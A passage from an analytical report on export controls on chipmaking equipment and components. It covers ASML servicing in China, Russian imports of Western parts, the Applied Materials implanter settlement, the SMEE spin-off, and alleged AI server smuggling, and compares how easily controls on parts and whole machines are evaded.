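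Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, seems to agree. According to TrendForce, he told a Dutch newspaper that ASML wanted to keep servicing its machines partly to prevent Chinese companies from maintaining them themselves and perhaps leaking sensitive information. That argument makes sense only if those companies could learn to do the maintenance. But ASML also has a commercial reason to make it. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the company could lose up to $9 billion in sales under the American bill, which would restrict both new machines and servicing.

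In October 2025, however, TrendForce relayed a report from unnamed sources that Chinese engineers had damaged an ASML scanner while taking it apart to study it and had to ask ASML for help. Dismantling a machine to copy it is more drastic than maintaining it, but the story suggests that some local teams still cannot restore a scanner to working order.

ASML's machines can last a long time with support. ASML says about 95% of its PAS 5500 scanners, an older series, are still in use, or roughly 1,800 machines. The company attributes this to refurbishment, and customers can also buy refurbished parts. The figure doesn't show how long a scanner would last without the manufacturer.

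After a complete cut-off, many scanners would probably keep running, but with more downtime and lower yields on the most demanding layers. Chinese plants could move the worst machines to easier layers or older chips, and break up a few for parts. The loss of advanced chips could still be large, because multi-patterning is sensitive to small errors. Light sources and lenses would probably set the eventual limit, since Chinese suppliers find them the hardest subsystems to replace.

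### What evidence would decide it

ASML's service records would settle much of the argument, because they would show how many of the six-monthly services its own staff carry out, how many customers do themselves, and how often a local team needs help from abroad. The Arizona team solves 95% of problems locally, but it works for ASML, so that figure doesn't measure how much customers can do themselves.

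The American tools in China's advanced plants would be the best available test. If SMIC's Lam etch tools have run for as many hours a month since 2022 as the same models in Taiwan, Chinese plants can keep at least some complicated machines running without the manufacturer. SMIC must have these figures but has little reason to publish them. Who has been repairing the tools also matters, because a stricter rule could end any help from the American companies' foreign staff.

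If ASML did have to leave China, the first year would help show whether local engineers could maintain its machines. Under the CNAS forecast, output should fall clearly after two missed services. If local engineers can cope, plants should make about as many wafers but fewer good advanced chips. Stored spares would probably be running out sooner than planned if the price of used stages, lasers and lenses rose sharply, or if Chinese plants began breaking up working scanners for parts.

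## Is it easier to evade controls on parts than on whole machines?

The four main ways around an export control are smuggling, resale through third countries, purchases by unlisted companies with ties to a listed one, and buying used goods. If ASML stopped supporting Chinese plants, for example, the plants would look for stages, lasers and lenses on the second-hand market. Parts seem easier to get than whole machines by any of these routes, but the evidence since 2020 only partly supports this.

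### Which routes are legal

Smuggling, which is always illegal, involves hiding goods or lying about what they are or who will use them. The goods can be as small as the O-rings that Canadian border officers found in cargo bound for Iran, or as large as Toshiba Machine's 220-tonne mills, which left Japan under a false description.

Resale is harder to classify. A Turkish dealer who buys European bearings for stock and later sells them to Russia may break no Turkish law. The sale can still break American law, which covers some goods even outside the United States, or European law if a European company took part.

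Whether affiliates can buy lawfully depends on how the control is worded. When the US affiliates rule isn't in force, a sister company of a listed firm can usually buy American goods lawfully, unless it is merely a front for that firm. The rules for used goods vary with the item and the destination. Tom's Hardware quotes the Dutch foreign ministry as saying that some parts of lithography machines need no export licence.

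Trade statistics do not separate evasion from lawful sales. According to a Nikkei analysis that KrASIA republished, China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore in 2025 and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, more than double the Malaysian figure for 2024. The combined total is over four times what China imported directly from the United States. The analyst Charles Shi attributes the increase mainly to American toolmakers' own plants, although the figures look like large-scale rerouting. Lam Research is expanding production in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA manufacture in Singapore. Their sales from these plants are lawful unless a specific rule covers the machine or the buyer.

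A listed Chinese toolmaker that buys a Japanese pump because it can't get an American one isn't evading anything either.

### Western parts in Russian weapons

Russia's purchases of Western electronics since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 are the best-measured case. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and other suppliers banned exports to Russia of parts its arms makers need. Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, used shipment-level Russian customs records to track two groups of goods. "Battlefield goods" are the 45 customs categories the coalition prioritized, such as chips, radio equipment and bearings. "Critical components" are a wider group that also includes car parts.

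| Average monthly imports | Battlefield goods | Critical components |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | $1.04 billion | $3.21 billion |
| March to July 2022 | $0.57 billion | $1.69 billion |
| August to December 2022 | $1.04 billion | $2.41 billion |
| January to October 2023 | $0.93 billion | $2.29 billion |

The controls nearly halved Russia's imports of battlefield goods for five months, and then Russian buyers found new routes. In 2023 these imports were 10% below the pre-war average. That comparison may overstate the controls' effect, because Russia stockpiled before the invasion, importing $1.59 billion a month in the last quarter of 2021. Without that quarter, the pre-war average is about $0.89 billion a month, slightly less than Russia imported in 2023.

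But these figures are in dollars, and prices had risen. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* describes a study that found Russian imports of Chinese ball bearings rose by 76% in value between 2021 and 2024 but fell by 13% in volume. Russia was paying about twice as much per bearing. If prices across the whole list had risen by 40% (a hypothetical figure), a 10% fall in value would mean 36% fewer goods.

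The customs records also explain why the controls were so hard to enforce. For battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, the share involving coalition countries fell at each step from maker to buyer:

| Step | Share in coalition countries |
|---|---|
| Headquarters of the company responsible for the product | 43.9% |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% |
| Last seller before Russia | 9.7% |
| Country that shipped the goods to Russia | 4.8% |

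Coalition customs officers could therefore inspect only about a twentieth of the trade on its way to Russia. Companies in mainland China and Hong Kong made more than two-thirds of the final sales. Bilousova and her colleagues caution that not all of this trade broke the law, since the rules contain exemptions.

Russian customs data have since become incomplete, so later work relies on what exporting countries report. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that the value of Russia's imports of 50 high-priority types of goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period. China now supplies about three-quarters of these goods. The fall is much larger than the customs records show, but it is probably an overestimate because the tracker misses some trade. For example, the United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of these goods in 2023, publishes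 no suitable figures.

One episode suggests that pressure on intermediaries can work. Russia's monthly imports of one group of electronic components from India rose from $1–10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. In July, an American Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks that they could face penalties for handling such deals. There was no similar collapse in imports from China, which has far more of the trade.

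The second edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that by 2025 Russia was paying about 300% more than China's other customers for the same categories of goods. Compared with world prices, though, Russia's premium across all suppliers stayed below 50% for most of the war and seems to have declined recently. The first figure is higher because it compares Russia only with China's other customers, who may buy cheaper models in bulk. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, so the controls can't explain all of the 2025 premium. The lower figure is close to the 43% calculated earlier for a smuggler who loses three shipments in ten to seizure.

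### What the wreckage contains

Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022) summarizes an early count of foreign parts in captured and destroyed weapons by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. RUSI examined 27 weapons and other military systems and found at least 450 different foreign parts, 317 of them apparently from American companies. RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022) reports that many of these parts are also used in household goods such as microwaves and needed no export licence.

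By January 2024 Ukrainian officials had documented 2,797 parts, 95% from producers in coalition countries and 4% from China. In June 2025 the database of Ukraine's military intelligence agency (HUR), *Components in the aggressor`s weapon*, listed 4,876 parts in 170 weapons. By August 2026 the count had reached 5,816 parts in 202 weapons, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (2026). The average was about 29 parts per weapon on both dates. The total has grown because investigators have examined more weapons, so it is weak evidence of whether the controls are getting better or worse.

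The counts do show that Russian designers hadn't switched to Chinese chips by early 2024, when Ukrainian experts found no clear evidence of substitution. Either the Western parts were better or replacing them meant too much redesign. Russia still increased its missile output, from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 by the end of 2023, by Ukrainian government estimates. Nobody knows how many it would have made with free access to parts.

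### Chips and machine tools in the same war

Russia's imports also allow a rough comparison between components and finished equipment. Computer-controlled machine tools and their components are the only group of goods in the trackers whose imports have grown since the controls began. Russia bought most of these from the coalition before the war and has since turned to Chinese makers, paying a premium of about 300%. Imports of integrated circuits have fallen. Hong Kong, now the largest reported source, barely replaces the roughly $20 million a month that the Netherlands alone sent in 2021.

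The availability of Chinese substitutes explains this result. Chinese factories make machine tools that Russian plants can use, but Russia found no Chinese substitute for many of the Western chips. Based on size alone, we would expect the opposite result, since a machine tool can weigh several tonnes, while a year's supply of chips for a missile factory might fit in a van.

However, the comparison probably exaggerates the contrast. Russian customs recorded about $206 million of semiconductor imports a month in 2023, roughly ten times the old Dutch figure. The categories may not match exactly, but much of the chip trade is evidently missing from exporters' statistics, while machine tools are harder to leave out of them.

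Western machines still reach Russia as well. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found that Russia's imports of Western-made industrial equipment had fallen by 23% in value, but that imports of metalworking machines and measuring instruments had risen. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Exposes Foreign Tech Sustaining Russia’s War Machine* reports that Ukrainian intelligence has identified 1,454 pieces of foreign equipment in 181 Russian defence plants, though Russia may have bought many of them before 2022.

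### The implanters that went through South Korea

The largest recent settlement over chip tools concerns ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change how it conducts electricity. Applied Materials built the main modules of its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts. The outer enclosure and the automated wafer loader came from Asia through Singapore, and the pieces were assembled in the customer's plant.

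BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes how Applied Materials changed the way it supplied SMIC when SMIC became a restricted customer. In spring 2020 the company began planning for possible limits on its Chinese sales. On 25 September BIS told it that certain goods for SMIC needed a licence, and in December BIS added SMIC to the Entity List. While its licence applications were pending, Applied Materials partly built the modules in Gloucester and sent them, with nearly all the remaining parts, to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished and tested them and shipped them to SMIC.

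The company's trade staff believed that enough work in Korea made the modules foreign. They relied on "substantial transformation", a test from customs law that is not in the export rules. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block for shipments that passed their checklist. BIS concluded that the modules had remained American because production began in the United States and almost all the parts came from there.

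The order lists 54 shipments and two attempted ones between 2020 and 2022, worth about $126 million. Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods, which BIS calls the legal maximum. Freifeld and Ward of Reuters report that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their related investigations.

The enclosures and loading units from Singapore were always legal, because they were foreign-made and fell outside the American rules. So only part of each machine reached SMIC illegally.

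The company thought it was allowed to send the modules, so their size didn't help to stop the trade. A clearer rule or an earlier check might have stopped it. A firm that knows a sale is illegal, by contrast, has to weigh the profit against the risk of a penalty. With a 30% margin and a fine of twice the price, the sale is profitable on average only if the chance of a fine is below 15%, leaving aside the threat of losing its export rights.

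SMIC's managers had told Applied Materials that implanters were the bottleneck in expanding SMIC's Beijing operations. Denying SMIC that one tool would probably have slowed the expansion, but perhaps not for long. Applied Materials' managers worried that foreign competitors could quickly supply most of what SMIC bought from them, and one wrote that several were already "knocking on their door".

### A spin-off and two purchasing companies

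The scanner maker SMEE has been on the Entity List since 2022. In February 2025 it spun off a new lithography company, AMIES Technology, which was not on the list. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, found that SMEE transferred several thousand patents to AMIES, making it their sole or joint owner, in areas such as wafer alignment and laser heating. Starting in December 2025, a month after Washington suspended the affiliates rule, SMEE also sold AMIES two subsidiaries. One of them, Shanghai Weiyao, processes metal parts and sold for 228.5 million yuan (about $33 million), according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's ASML challenger SMEE to focus on tool development*.

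Nobody has shown that this was illegal. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at CSET, told Kharon that the spin-off could well have legitimate business motives. AMIES concentrates on machines for packaging chips, which it can sell now, while SMEE works on machines that print circuits, which are harder to make. But Feldgoise said that SMEE had created a company "able to purchase U.S.-origin items more easily". The two companies share minority owners and board members. The affiliates rule applied to firms majority-owned by a listed firm, so a revived rule would probably not cover AMIES unless it has such an owner.

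An affiliate like AMIES can buy American parts for its own machines, using designs and staff that came from SMEE, the listed firm, without passing anything back to it. SMEE is also a shareholder of Shanghai Aishengna, the reported maker of China's immersion scanners, according to Tom's Hardware.

BIS can respond by listing new intermediaries one at a time. In September 2025 it added two Chinese firms, GMC Semiconductor Technology and Jicun Semiconductor Technology, for acquiring equipment for SMIC's listed Beijing units, The Express Tribune reported. That case shows that purchasing through another company can work for equipment as well as parts.

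### Second-hand scanner parts

Of the routes around controls, the used market most clearly favours parts over whole machines, and it supplies Russian firms as well as Chinese plants. According to *Russian firms bought spare parts for 25-year-old ASML machines, says newspaper Trouw* (The Star, 2024), Russian firms bought spares for 1990s ASML machines on secondary markets in 2022 and 2023 despite EU sanctions. The article is a Reuters story based on a Dutch newspaper's reading of Russian customs documents.

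Buying used parts may not break any rule. TNW summarizes a report that Zeiss lenses had turned up in Chinese-built scanners, but the report didn't allege anything unlawful. Even where a rule exists, officials may struggle to apply it. Tom's Hardware notes that a like-for-like replacement is hard to tell from an upgrade, technically and legally, especially when outsiders do the work. Plants also take consumable parts from one of their machines to repair others, an industry executive told Nikkei.

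No comparable trade in the most advanced complete scanners is publicly known. ASML denied selling an EUV machine to China after a 2026 report of American concern about one, according to Reuters.

### Finished servers, smuggled in quantity

AI servers test the idea that finished equipment is harder to smuggle than parts, because they are ready to use but small enough to move by the pallet.

In October 2026 US authorities arrested a California technology executive accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). Prosecutors say the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork (Uko 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). The servers' alleged value is more than twice that of the implanter modules.

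In a second case, the Justice Department unsealed charges on 8 December 2026 against Shuwei Sam Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly worked on behalf of the data-centre company Megaspeed. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors say that Shao's companies concealed who the servers were for, and that replicas stood in during US inspections after the real servers had gone to China. These are allegations, and one of the three defendants is awaiting trial.

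EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* covers five prosecutions whose records describe relabelled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers. The Commerce Department has also said it will require licences for advanced chips going to five countries, with an exception for American-based firms.

Some chips may reach Chinese users without smuggling. A CBS investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained Nvidia chips and that some had leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Whether that is legal depends on the chip, the destination and the final user.

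### Size, sellers and service

The cases can be set side by side to see which features go with evasion.

| Good | Part or whole | Size | Sellers | Expert fitting or service | Known evasion or substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | Whole | Very large | ASML only | Essential | None confirmed for a complete machine |
| Ion implanter | Whole, shipped as modules | Large | Several makers | Needed | 54 shipments, by the maker itself |
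| Scanner lens | Subsystem | Medium | Zeiss, to ASML only; used-parts dealers | Essential | Reported in Chinese scanners, number unknown |
| Machine tool | Whole | Large | Many makers, some Chinese | Some | Russian imports rose, mostly from China |
| AI server | Whole | Small | Nvidia's chips, but many resellers | Little | Alleged cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Ordinary chip | Component | Tiny | Many makers and distributors | None | Thousands of parts in Russian weapons |

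Whether a good is a part or a whole machine is, by itself, a poor predictor of how easily buyers can evade controls on it. AI servers are whole machines and ordinary chips are parts, yet both pass through many hands, work without the maker's help, and have reached forbidden users in quantity. Lenses and complete scanners come from a single source and need experts to set them up. Neither has been easy to get, although used lenses have apparently leaked out.

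Size matters less than it seems to, since being large did not prevent evasion of the controls on the Toshiba mills or the implanters. Small size mostly helps when the buyer has to hide the goods, and it makes large numbers of them harder to check.

The number of sellers, including resellers, is the explanation that best fits the cases. Nvidia dominates its market much as ASML does, but its chips pass through server builders, distributors and data-centre operators, any of whom might resell them. ASML installs its own machines, and its engineers return to service many of them, so they would soon notice a missing machine and probably wouldn't be fooled by a replica. Service therefore helps suppliers in two ways, because buyers need it and because it shows the seller where the machines are.

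Six goods are too few to settle the question, and they include only cases that somebody discovered. Small parcels of parts are probably less likely to be found than crated machines, so the known cases may understate how often parts get through. Parts tend to be smaller than the machines they go into and to have more sellers, so the common view that controls on parts are easier to evade is often right in practice.

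But a buyer who collects parts illegally still needs all of them, and the builders of China's EUV prototype couldn't get good enough optics.
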